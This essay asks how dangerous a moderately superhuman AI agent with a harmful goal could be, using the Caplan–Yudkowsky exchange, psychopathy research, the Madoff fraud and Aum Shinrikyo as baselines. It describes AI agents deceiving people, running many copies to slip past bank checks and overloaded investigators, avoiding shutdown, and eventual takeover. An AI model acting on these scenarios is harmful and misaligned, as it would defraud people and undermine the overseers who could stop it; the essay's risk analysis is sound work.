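# How dangerous would a moderately superhuman AI with a harmful goal be in ordinary society?

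## The question, and the kind of AI it concerns

A moderately superhuman AI is about as good as the best human professionals in most fields, or somewhat better. Physics, missing information and human resistance still limit what it can do. The best-known warnings about AI instead concern a machine so far beyond human intelligence that nobody could hope to stop it. In March 2016, an exchange on an economics blog raised, almost by accident, the question of what a moderately superhuman AI would do with a harmful goal in a society that has banks, courts, police and suspicious neighbours. The exchange was between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity.

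### An unanswered question from 2016

Caplan had asked people who fear one particular disaster why they worry about that one and not the many others. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with four statements and asked which of them Caplan denied. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a clever AI is not automatically nice. The second, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and hiding one's intentions. His example was the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is paperclips. It could turn the atoms in people's bodies into paperclips without hating anyone. The third is that AIs may gain ability very fast, end up far more capable than humans, or both. The fourth, which Yudkowsky drew from the other three, is that unfriendly AI is a critical problem that somebody has to solve.

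Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and accepted the whole second statement. He rejected the third because he thought the economist Robin Hanson had won an earlier debate with Yudkowsky about sudden leaps in ability. The remaining claims seemed to him a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or species, including humanity, is automatically nice. The conclusion would follow only if AIs had a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that plausible, but only because he expected governments to build such AIs on purpose, and this scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. Given the part that human error and passion have played in nuclear politics, a larger role for AIs made him slightly less worried.

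An AI no more dangerous than a government could still be among the most dangerous things on Earth, because the worst governments of the twentieth century killed millions of people.

In a comment below Caplan's reply, Yudkowsky tried to find out why Caplan was not worried. He suggested that Caplan might think a paperclip maximiser would be harmless even if it was smarter than people, that one of around human intelligence would be harmless and was unlikely to become much smarter, or that AIs as un-nice as that were improbable unless governments made them so. Caplan does not appear to have answered. His later writing fits the last explanation best. In *AGI Will Be Just Like Subservience Except*, published in his newsletter, Bet On It, he reviews a film about a murderous robot and argues that real AIs will obey their owners because nearly all customers want obedience. That argument is about which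 goals AIs will have. It is still hard to tell whether Caplan thinks an AI of roughly human ability would be dangerous if it did have a bad goal.

The two men did go on to bet. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 and gets back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced a second bet on the same terms, $250 against $500, with Greg Colburn. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth on 1 January 2030. He would still win if an AI bankrupted a country, or killed a million people and ruled the survivors, so the bets give no evidence about harms short of extinction.

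An economist who spoke to Liron Shapira, who writes a newsletter on AI risk, noticed the same gap in his own thinking. He had rated the risk as low because he had pictured only a "computer god" and thought the arguments that it would kill everyone were plainly wrong. When he began to think about AI agents, he decided he had not considered the most likely cases at all.

### The agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or program code. The agent considered here acts through the channels that any person or firm has. It can earn, buy, hire, persuade and sue, and it can also deceive, steal and break into computers, as people do. It has no miracle weapon and no words that make everyone obey. It can try social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into doing something unsafe, but some people will refuse.

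Even if the AI is only as intelligent as a very able person, the largest difference between them is that many copies of the AI can run at once, given enough compute. A copy is one running instance of a trained model, and compute is the computing power needed to train and run an AI, which developers count in arithmetic operations or in chips. Software can also run faster than a brain, and it does not age.

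In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) imagines a program that has exactly the thoughts Albert Einstein would have had, only a thousand times faster. Starting from the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity some days later. In a year, it would do what Einstein could have done in a thousand years at his peak. Aaronson then adds AI versions of other great minds, and thousands of copies, all talking to one another. Their ability to act in the physical world would still be limited, and at their speed, they would wait a very long time for human physicists to run an experiment. He still expects that they would become the predominant intellectual force on Earth, and he is happy to call the result superintelligence.

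No member of this crowd is cleverer than its human original. The phrase "as able as the best professionals" describes one copy working at a human pace. A claim that human-level AI is safe or deadly means little unless the person making it also specifies how many copies there are and how fast they run.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, Aaronson's opponent in that debate, thinks speed would help much less than the story suggests. Particle accelerators and clinical trials produce data only as fast as physical processes allow, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science by as much. Aaronson's reply addresses the search for good theories instead. He points out that his imagined AI already has Einstein's talent for shortcuts before anyone speeds it up. Pinker seems right about the delays, and they affect fraud as well as physics. An agent may read a contract in a second,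 but it still has to wait for bank transfers, court dates and clerks. Copying the agent reduces this problem more than speeding it up does, since a thousand copies can wait on a thousand separate transactions at the same time.

Despite these advantages, the agent, unlike a person, can exist only where somebody pays for chips and electricity. If only the developer has the trained model, the developer can in principle switch off every copy. But if the model has open weights, meaning the developer has published the trained parameters, anyone with the hardware can run it and no one can withdraw it.

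It also matters whether one agent has a harmful goal or a whole population of copies does. Copies of one model start out with the same dispositions, so a harmful goal that training put into one of them is probably in the others too. Sharing a goal doesn't mean they are working together. They may be doing unrelated tasks for unrelated customers, with no means of contact and no reason to trust each other. Their common origin is also a weakness as well as a strength, because investigators who catch one copy learn something about all of them, which is not the case with a human gang.

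### Goals and levels of harm

An indifferent agent, such as Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser, harms people only when doing so serves some other goal, whereas a malicious agent has harming people as its goal. People sometimes call an indifferent AI psychopathic, meaning only that it gives no weight to the welfare of others and feels no guilt about hurting them. Used this way, the word is not a diagnosis and does not imply cruelty.

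An indifferent agent that wants money will leave a victim alone if robbing him costs more than it brings in, whereas a malicious agent will spend all its money on doing damage. Others can therefore deter the indifferent agent, outbid it or trade with it, which is why some people expect the law to restrain it. But it also looks normal for longer, because most of what it does is what any ambitious business would do.

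Four levels of harm are worth keeping apart.

1. Harm to individuals. An agent poses as a grandson in trouble and talks a pensioner out of her savings.
2. Harm to an institution. An agent empties a company's accounts and corrupts its records, and the company has to close.
3. Harm to thousands of people or to a whole country. An agent cuts off a region's electricity for a week in winter.
4. Takeover, an outcome in which humans can no longer remove AI systems from power. An army has handed its drones to AI control, the systems ignore the order to stand down, and nobody has the means to enforce it.

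The third level covers a wide range, and a case at its lower end has little in common with a national catastrophe. The fourth level, takeover, differs in kind from the third because the people who would repair the damage are no longer in control. After a fraud or a blackout, courts, insurers and engineers can still repair some of the harm. A takeover need not involve extinction, or even more deaths than a bad case at the third level.

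### Does intelligence bring power?

Pinker argues against alarm in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), from which he adapted the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*. He sees two fallacies in the usual fears. The first is to confuse intelligence with motivation. Humans combine intelligence with a wish to dominate because natural selection is a competition, but a designed system need not have that wish. The second is to treat intelligence as a single power that can solve any problem if there is enough of it. Pinker sees it as a collection of separate devices, each with knowledge of some domain that is gained slowly through contact with the world. He concludes that an AI with a will to power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless humans cooperated with it. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, in which a superintelligent program thinks up a better chip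 in an instant but still needs a factory to make it, and the factory needs energy, airlocks and materials from all over the world.

Parts of this are out of date. Pinker wrote that he knew of no project to build an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all kinds of intellectual work. *Artificial Intelligence*, a later survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, quotes both Google DeepMind and OpenAI naming that as their aim. The first fallacy does not matter here, because the question assumes a harmful goal. The argument about cooperation is the relevant one, and it does not depend on how good software was in 2018.

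Pinker's argument is weakest in what it assumes about cooperation. People often cooperate with strangers for money without asking what the work is for, and a courier does not need to share the sender's goals. An agent that can earn or steal money and pass for an ordinary client can therefore buy much of the cooperation Pinker says it lacks. It cannot buy all of it, because some cooperation requires a licence, an in-person meeting, or years of trust, and large or strange orders attract questions. So the sceptical position becomes a claim about how much harm an agent can do with hired help before somebody notices. That claim is reasonable, but it needs evidence. Caplan reaches a similar view for different reasons. He doubts there will be large gaps in ability, and he expects the worst AIs to be instruments of bad governments, which the world has so far lived with.

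A second position does not assume that AI is more intelligent than people. Bales and colleagues separate "supercapability", where an AI gains power because it is far better than people at the relevant tasks, from "supernumerosity", where AIs gain power because there are so many of them. For supernumerosity, they cite Holden Karnofsky, who argued in 2022 that a large enough population of human-level AIs could defeat humanity if they worked together. In a third route they mention, people hand power to AI systems because the systems are useful, as when a military lets AI run its drones.

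Others hold that the danger begins only with far greater intelligence, and that until then society can deal with a hostile AI as it deals with criminals. Yudkowsky's four statements are a source for this position, because his conclusion depends on the third, which is about rapid gains and large differences in ability. Without it, what he calls the default outcome, the conversion of everything within reach into something worthless, no longer follows. But he did not infer that a lesser AI would be safe, and his question to Caplan suggests that he thought the opposite.

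The factual disagreement behind these positions is whether many competent workers can substitute for a brilliant one. They clearly can in some kinds of work, such as fraud, where a thousand competent people steal more than one. But a thousand competent people may get nowhere in other kinds, such as designing a weapon that nobody has thought of. The more that serious harm comes from work like fraud, the less it matters whether AI ever becomes much smarter than people.

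### Where a harmful goal could come from

The discussion so far assumes that the AI has a harmful goal. Someone might give it one deliberately, as Caplan expects governments to do, or it might acquire one by accident through reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries a task, receives a score (the reward), and changes so as to score better next time. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. In reward misspecification, the score doesn't accurately measure what the designers want. One system, trained on a boat-racing game with the game's points as its reward, steered in circles to collect points instead of trying to win the race. In goal misgeneralisation, the score is accurate, but the system learns a goal that matches it only in the situations met in training. Another system, which had to gather apples and avoid monsters, learned to pick up shields and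 kept doing so where there were no monsters. A system might also behave well during development and become dangerous only after release.

There are objections to each step. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and revise the monstrous ones. Bales and colleagues reply that many capable people in history did not do this. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, points out that developers do not draw goals at random from everything imaginable. Eric Drexler, another researcher, thinks advanced AI could do its work without having goals of its own. Going round in circles, as the boat did, is also very different from running a campaign of fraud. The examples show that training can produce goals nobody intended, but not how often those goals would be harmful. We also can't infer how likely a harmful goal is from how dangerous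 an AI with one would be.

### What AI can do in 2026

In the same March 2016 comment, Yudkowsky considered an AI that passes a "no-holds-barred" Turing test, in which a judge may probe any human ability that fits into an hour's conversation. He wrote that he would be pretty shocked if life as we know it was still going on two years later. He would be shocked even to see an AI pass the test before the end of the world, because he believed that a machine must be strictly superhuman to imitate a human that well.

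AI systems have now passed a Turing test, though not that one. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked which was the human. Over 1,023 games with students and paid online participants, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports similar results from a version with 15-minute games, with 59% for GPT-5, 56% for LLaMa and 17% for ELIZA.

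Fifteen minutes is a quarter of Yudkowsky's hour, and the judges did not test as hard as they could have. Small talk came up in 61% of the five-minute games, and any test of knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The few judges who typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for making a chatbot drop its instructions were right most often, so expert judges would probably have done better. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) makes the general point that the choice of participants, the length of the conversation and the interface all affect who passes.

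A wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor comes closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) explains its terms, and the prediction-market page *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* reproduces its rules. Each of three judges spends two hours with the computer and two hours with each of three humans. Forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of a pass before 2030 at 85% (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). Their median date for a pass on a long, informed and adversarial test in general was May 2029. On the published evidence, Yudkowsky's condition remains unmet. Stronger models have replaced the ones that Jones and Bergen tested, and the condition may now be unmet more because of the tests' limits than the machines'. Even someone who counted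 the May 2026 result as a pass would have to wait until May 2028 to see whether to be shocked.

The weaker result is already of some use to an agent that has to work through ordinary channels. Such an agent needs a landlord, a supplier or a job applicant to take it for a person over a few messages, which is easier than fooling an expert for an hour because those people are not looking for a machine. But the models in the study did this well only after the researchers had told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that instruction, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. Benjamin Bergen, one of the two researchers, says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what appearing human would take. An agent without a human helper would have to devise its own persona.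 The study also covers only chat. Judging whether agents can run a business, raise money, keep up a false identity for days or act together against a target requires evidence from trials in which they have tried to do these things and from incidents in which nobody had asked them to.

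## One person without scruples: psychopathy and the Madoff fraud

Every society already contains people who give almost no weight to the welfare of others. Each has a human mind, one body and the same access to jobs, banks and courts as everybody else. The harm they do is a baseline for the harm a single AI agent of human ability could do if it had no scruples and nobody had copied it.

### How clinicians measure psychopathy

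*Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson, 2026) defines psychopathy as a combination of manipulation, callous disregard for other people's rights, thrill-seeking, poor control of anger, impulsiveness and persistent antisocial behaviour. People have these traits to different degrees. Psychopathy overlaps with antisocial personality disorder, a more common diagnosis, but many people with that diagnosis do not have strong psychopathic traits.

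The standard test for psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. An assessor interviews the person, studies the case files, and scores twenty items for a total between 0 and 40. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30. Hare developed the checklist in prisons, and a few items, such as juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, record trouble with the law, so a callous person who has never been caught will score lower. Hervey Cleckley, whose work in the 1940s influenced Hare, had put more weight on personality. He described people who felt no remorse, shame or love but seemed normal and even charming, and he thought some of them never committed a crime.

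Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on the test. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled fifteen studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics and found a prevalence of 4.5% overall, but only 1.2% when measured with the PCL-R. Many of the studies used self-report questionnaires, and two of them counted students as psychopaths for scoring 3 or more on eight of sixteen items. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* lists much higher claims for particular groups, of 6%, 12% and 21%. About 1% is the more cautious figure for the general population, although only a handful of the pooled studies used the PCL-R or its short form.

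Psychopaths are twenty to twenty-five times more likely than other people to be in prison, according to *The Criminal Psychopath* (Kiehl and Hoffman, 2011). If they make up 1% of the population, they would be roughly 17 to 20% of prisoners.

A high PCL-R score is not in itself a reason to think someone clever, because none of the test's twenty items measures intelligence, although Cleckley did list good "intelligence" among the outward signs of psychopathy. Lack of remorse removes a restraint on what a person will do without making the person more capable.

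### What it costs

The best-known estimate of what psychopathy costs the United States is about $460 billion a year. Kiehl and Hoffman reached it by attributing a fifth of the estimated total cost of American crime to psychopaths, which implies a total of about $2.3 trillion. That total goes back to work by the economist David Anderson and is very broad. His later update, *The Aggregate Cost of Crime in the United States* (2021), includes police, courts and victims' losses, as well as private security, fear, and the time people lose avoiding crime and recovering from it. The website Psychopathy Is, in *Facts & Figures*, wrongly presents the $460 billion as a cost to the criminal justice system.

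The fifth is a rough but plausible guess. It is close to the share of prisoners worked out above, but a group's share of prisoners need not match its share of the damage. Chinchilla and colleagues cite a more direct measurement by Coid and Yang, in which people with psychopathy were 0.7% of the British population and accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years. This supports the guess for violence but not for fraud. Chinchilla and colleagues then apply the same fifth to the cost of American violent crime, which they put at more than $800 billion a year, and get more than $150 billion. This method attributes every crime committed by psychopaths to psychopathy, including those they would have committed anyway because they were poor, drunk or in bad company.

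A newer estimate by Gatner (2022) ranges from $245.5 billion to $1,591.6 billion a year. *What is this measuring?* (2023), a comment on the estimate, urges caution about the estimate's definition of psychopathy and its assumptions. Given so wide a range, we can conclude only that the cost is probably in the hundreds of billions.

One per cent of American adults was about 2.3 million people when Kiehl and Hoffman wrote, so $460 billion a year comes to around $200,000 per psychopath, much of it in fear and precautions rather than stolen money. A few do far more damage and many do far less. But the average human-level agent without scruples harms individuals, and a country can keep functioning with millions of them.

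### Why such people do not run society

Some psychopaths may hold a good deal of power. Sanz-García and colleagues found higher rates of psychopathy in samples from organisations than among students or the general public, and they discuss "successful psychopaths", whose fearlessness and confidence help them at work. They also describe an online survey of 5,400 people by the psychologist Kevin Dutton, in which the British professions with the strongest psychopathic traits included company chief executives and lawyers, but also priests, chefs and civil servants. The survey measured self-reported traits, so it doesn't show that psychopaths run companies.

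Several things could explain why psychopaths have not taken over everything else. At around 1% of the population, they are too few to form a bloc, and a shared lack of conscience gives two people no reason to help each other and good reason to expect betrayal. Everyone else can combine against them, as citizens do through the police and countries do through alliances. Chinchilla and colleagues link psychopathic traits to lower job satisfaction among coworkers and less productive work, so a psychopath who rises in an organisation may weaken the organisation he hoped to use. Psychopaths also die like everyone else, which limits how long any one of them can hold power.

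Impulsiveness may matter more than any of these. It is part of the clinical definition of psychopathy, and somebody who loses his temper and acts on whims will have trouble with a plan that takes ten years. An indifferent AI could be perfectly patient, so the average psychopath is a poor model for it. A better model is a person who deceived others calmly for a long time, whether or not a clinician would have diagnosed him as a psychopath.

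### How Madoff's fraud worked

Bernard Madoff was respected on Wall Street. He had founded his firm in 1960 with $5,000 of savings, built it into one of the largest dealers in its market, and chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange. According to *The Madoff Case*, an anonymous online account and so a weak source, the genuine trading business occupied two floors of a Manhattan tower, and the fraud occupied the floor below, behind a locked door, with a handful of clerks and one programmer.

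Clients gave Madoff money to invest in large American companies and in options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. He did not make the trades. His staff produced statements that showed purchases and steady gains, and when a client wanted money back, Madoff paid with other clients' deposits. A Ponzi scheme like this can continue as long as the cash on hand and new deposits cover the withdrawals, and clients who believe they are earning well have little reason to withdraw.

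The invented profits explain why there are two very different figures for the size of the fraud. At 10% a year, for example, a $1 million deposit would appear on a statement as about $4.6 million after sixteen years, even though nothing had been earned. The familiar figure of about $65 billion is the total of the clients' last statements. The real loss was far smaller. The Madoff Trustee (2026), the official winding up the firm, reports one payment of $926 million that covered 4.602% of the claims he had accepted, which implies claims of about $20 billion. Accepted claims only approximate the money people put in and lost.

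Victims have recovered most of the money they lost. BakerHostetler, the trustee's law firm, reports recoveries of more than $15.485 billion. SIPC (2026), the body that protects customers of failed brokers, reports that direct customers have received about 72.8% of their accepted claims. It has also advanced them up to $500,000 per claim. A separate Justice Department fund served a wider group, including 38,860 individuals as well as schools, charities and pension plans. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the fund's final payment would bring this group's average recovery to 93.71% of proven losses, and put total payouts from the trustee and the fund at about $19 billion.

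One man with a good reputation, false paperwork and a small staff caused harm at the lower end of the third level, where thousands of people suffer. The courts repaired much of the damage, though it has taken more than seventeen years. They could do this because much of the money had gone to people and firms that the trustee could find and sue. If an AI agent had spent the money on computing power, there would be much less to recover.

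### Sixteen years of warnings

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, had many chances to stop Madoff. Its internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) that the SEC received enough detailed complaints between June 1992 and Madoff's confession in December 2008 to justify a thorough investigation. It received six substantial complaints, and two financial journals published sceptical articles in 2001, according to ABC News in *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says*.

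People who complained about Madoff gave specific reasons. His returns hardly varied and had shown no relation to the stock market for over ten years, and nobody else could reproduce them with the strategy he described. One informant wrote that Madoff kept two sets of records and always carried the more interesting one. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, complained repeatedly. The Washington Times (2009) reported that he told a congressional panel he had needed only four hours to see through Madoff's figures.

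The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations of Madoff, none of them competent. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that one team consisted entirely of lawyers with little experience of share and options trading, and that examiners accepted Madoff's explanation that he timed the market by "gut feel". It also reports that a branch chief took an instant dislike to Markopolos and declined his file, which was several inches thick.

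A simple check would have ended the fraud. The Depository Trust Company holds shares on behalf of financial firms, so its records show what a firm owns. A January 2005 statement for one account listed $2.5 billion of shares in large companies, but Madoff held less than $18 million of such shares at the depository in total. An SEC lawyer testified that after the collapse it took a few days and a phone call to the depository to confirm that Madoff had made no trades with his investors' money.

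The Inspector General found no evidence that improper connections had influenced the examiners or that senior officials had interfered, and concluded that an SEC official's romantic relationship with Madoff's niece had not affected the examinations. The Inspector General instead blamed systematic breakdowns in how the SEC did its work. Senator Charles Grassley saw a "culture of deference" towards Wall Street's elite.

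During the 2008 financial crisis, Madoff's clients asked to withdraw more money than he had. He confessed to his sons, who reported him, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

Like Madoff, an AI running a Ponzi scheme would run short of cash when withdrawals exceeded deposits, however intelligent it was. A phone call to the depository would also expose the fraud just as well, unless the AI could corrupt the depository's records. But someone would have to make that call, and in Madoff's case nobody did for sixteen years.

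### Which of his limits would bind an AI?

A human offender has one body and limited time, needs accomplices, can lose their reputation, fears prison and grows old. Some of these limits don't apply to an AI agent, and others apply in a different form.

Madoff could be in only one meeting at a time, and he also had a real company to run. An AI can get around this limit by running copies of itself, as long as someone pays for the computing power. It can write to ten thousand investors in an afternoon, but because it has no body, it has to hire someone to meet any of them in person.

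Madoff needed clerks and a programmer to produce the false statements, and any of these accomplices could have gone to the police. An able AI could produce consistent false paperwork alone, so fewer people would be in a position to report the fraud. This advantage is smaller for crimes that require laboratories or transport, which is one reason a group that aims at mass killing, such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, needs many members.

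**Reputation.** Madoff's reputation mainly helped him commit fraud, though reputation is usually described as a limit because offenders can lose it. Clients trusted him and examiners believed him because he had run a real business for decades. A new AI agent has no such past. It could invent one or rely on the good name of the company that employs it, but an invented career will not survive the inquiries that a large investor's lawyers might make. The agent would probably have to start with smaller sums and less careful victims. However, an agent with many false names loses only one when a fraud is discovered, provided that investigators cannot connect it to the others.

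No court can imprison a program, but its operator can shut it down. An indifferent agent may want to avoid shutdown because it could then no longer pursue its goal. The threat is weaker if other copies will carry on with the same goal, unless the developer can withdraw the whole model, which isn't possible once the weights are open. Prison doesn't reliably deter people either, as Madoff's career shows.

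Madoff was 70 when he confessed. Software does not age, so an AI could in principle keep up a deception for longer than any human career. But developers keep replacing their models, so a twenty-year plan would have to survive many replacements.

The AI also has limits that Madoff never had. It runs on servers whose owner can cut off the power or notice an unexplained bill. An operator can record everything the AI reads, writes and does, whereas nobody could record Madoff's thoughts. These records are useful only if someone examines them, and an AI running on stolen or rented machines may have no operator who wants to.

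Banks also ask who owns an account, and an AI is not a legal person, so it can't open an account or own a company in its own name. It needs a human partner, an employer's account, or a false or stolen identity. A human partner is another accomplice who could talk and might want to keep the money.

### Would a thousand copies do a thousand times the harm?

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that copying matters much. Doubling the number of copies of a fraudster may not double the harm, because every copy faces the same bank checks and draws on the same limited supply of victims.

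Many copies of an AI clearly could not each earn as much as Madoff from frauds like his. He cost his clients about $20 billion over at least sixteen years, or at most $1.25 billion a year. At that rate, a thousand copies would take more than $1 trillion a year, and there are not enough rich and trusting investors for that. The copies would compete for the same deposits, and each fraud that collapsed would make the remaining investors more careful. Small frauds against ordinary people could grow much more, so income from email fraud is a better test of what many copies could earn.

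The argument about bank checks is weaker. Suppose a check stops 99 attempts out of 100, so that one person who tries once will almost certainly fail. If a hundred copies each try once and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the check detects a shared mistake, a hundred attempts are hardly better than one, and the bank learns what to look for next time. Whether copying defeats a check therefore depends on how varied the attempts are and how quickly banks share what they learn.

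Investigators are limited in number too. The SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff, who was famous, and still failed to make the phone call that would have exposed him. If there were a thousand smaller frauds under different names, somebody would have to notice each one, and most would involve sums too small to interest a federal agency. Harm would grow more slowly than the number of copies while investigators kept up, and faster once they had more cases than they could handle.

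## An organisation that wanted mass death: Aum Shinrikyo

Madoff hurt people because he wanted their money, but the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, wanted very large numbers of people to die. They had a fortune, trained scientists and the protection of the law while pursuing this goal. Few human cases come closer to a malicious agent with an organisation behind it.

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) give the fullest account of the sect's weapons work in *Aum Shinrikyo*. They interviewed and wrote to the sect's former leaders, some of them on death row. Bleek had worked on an early stage of that research, and his *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises it and adds his own reading.

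### How a yoga school became rich

Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind yoga teacher, opened a yoga school in 1984 and turned it into a sect in 1987. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) traces the sect's rise to August 1989, when the Tokyo government recognised it as a religious corporation. Under a 1947 law, written in reaction to the imperial government's treatment of religious groups, this status gave the sect large tax breaks and barred officials from investigating its "religious activities or doctrine". Officials read this to cover nearly everything a religious group did, including running businesses for profit. In theory the police could still investigate crimes, but Japanese experts told the Senate staff that this was difficult or impossible in practice.

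When Tokyo recognised the sect, it owned less than 430 million yen, or about $4.3 million. Six years later it had more than 100 billion yen, about $1 billion. Bleek puts its membership in Japan at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 in 1995. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations estimated 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, with about three times as many in Russia as in Japan.

Much of what the sect did with this money looked like business. Members ran affiliated companies, and the sect had its own lawyer. The Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told* describes a New York office, opened in 1987, that tried to buy advanced equipment and software. The sect controlled about two dozen properties in Japan and bought land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium. It bought rifles and a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. It recruited scientists and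 placed members inside the Japanese police and armed forces. It also raised money through crime. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that members abducted an estate agent in February 1995 to get money from him, and killed him.

### What the leaders wanted

Asahara had preached since 1985 that an apocalypse was coming. In February 1990 he and 24 followers stood for parliament. They spent millions of dollars, but Asahara won only about 1,700 of some 500,000 votes, probably fewer than the number of his followers who could have voted for him. After this humiliation the sect went from preparing to survive the apocalypse to trying to cause it. The Senate staff concluded that its leaders were willing to kill hundreds of thousands of people and that they expected the sect to emerge as the supreme power in Japan.

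So the malice was partly a means to power. Most of the murders the sect committed had even narrower motives. In November 1989 members killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented families opposed to the sect, his wife and their one-year-old son. The 1994 attack described below targeted judges hearing a case against the sect, and the 1995 attack was meant to disrupt a police investigation. An agent that wants mass death still has to spend much of its effort staying free to pursue it, and in doing so behaves much like an indifferent agent.

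### How many people it harmed

The sect tried to spread biological agents in 1990 and again in 1993. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, not even members who exposed themselves by accident.

Aum Shinrikyo did more damage with sarin, a nerve agent. On 27 June 1994 members released it in Matsumoto. The World Religions and Spirituality Project counts seven dead and more than 500 injured, while The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* counts eight dead. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on Tokyo underground trains. The Strategist counts 13 dead and more than 5,000 people admitted to hospital, few of them with serious injuries. Some later counts give 14 dead.

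Aum's two attacks belong at the lower end of the third level of harm, alongside Madoff's fraud, because thousands of people needed hospital care. Together they killed at most 22 people, though the leaders had been prepared to kill roughly ten thousand times as many. By comparison, Anders Breivik killed 77 people acting alone in Norway in 2011.

### Why it fell so far short

Bleek thinks the biological programme had several problems, each enough to make it fail. Most likely, the sect never obtained a dangerous organism. If it had obtained one, it would probably have failed to grow it, and even if it had succeeded, its crude equipment would have exposed few people.

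Much of the sect's difficulty came from secrecy. It avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared the police could trace its purchases, so it worked with material of doubtful quality. It also could not ask outside experts what was going wrong. According to Danzig and colleagues, secrecy cut the group off from skills it needed, and its hierarchy distorted its judgement of its own results. Only about a dozen people in the inner circle knew what the work was for, and they did much of it themselves, including assassinations.

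Those people had real qualifications, though often slightly the wrong ones. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but had little practical experience with bacteria. He lacked what researchers call tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Danzig, whose study CNAS published, says in the think tank's news item *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011): "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab."

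Asahara himself was another obstacle, because he started and stopped projects on a whim. His followers went to an archive in Serbia to look for plans of an earthquake machine, and they took an interest in giant mirrors floating in space. The study *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* suggests that a cult may be an especially poor kind of organisation for developing weapons. After the biological attacks failed, Asahara decided that the Americans had deliberately exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

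The sect persisted through years of failure, changed its methods, and eventually killed people. A more sensible leader with the same persistence would have been more dangerous.

### Why the police came late

The police had several chances to act against the sect before 1995. The Sakamoto family vanished in 1989, three months after the sect gained its legal status, and the Senate staff heard that the lack of any official response made the sect's leaders bolder. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase, without knowing that the sect was building a weapons plant on the land. In 1993 neighbours of one of the sect's buildings complained of a foul smell. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack. The police also failed to connect the sect with the Matsumoto attack, although Japanese newspapers had linked the two before the Tokyo attack.

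Like the SEC with Madoff, the Japanese police already held evidence that they could have understood with a routine check, but a law and a general reluctance to investigate religions held them back. American agencies had missed the sect completely. "They weren't on our radar screen", one senior official told the Senate staff.

The 1990 arrests still led the sect's leaders to expect a raid. They dismantled their weapons facilities and did not seriously resume biological work until 1992. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the police were remarkably lax, but that even the expectation of enforcement badly disrupted the sect. After the Tokyo attack, the police arrested about 400 members, including most of the leadership, and Japan hanged Asahara in 2018.

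### An AI in Asahara's place

If a malicious AI had led the sect with the same money and members, it would have avoided some of the sect's failures. It would not have looked for earthquake machines, and it would have had the patience that Asahara lacked.

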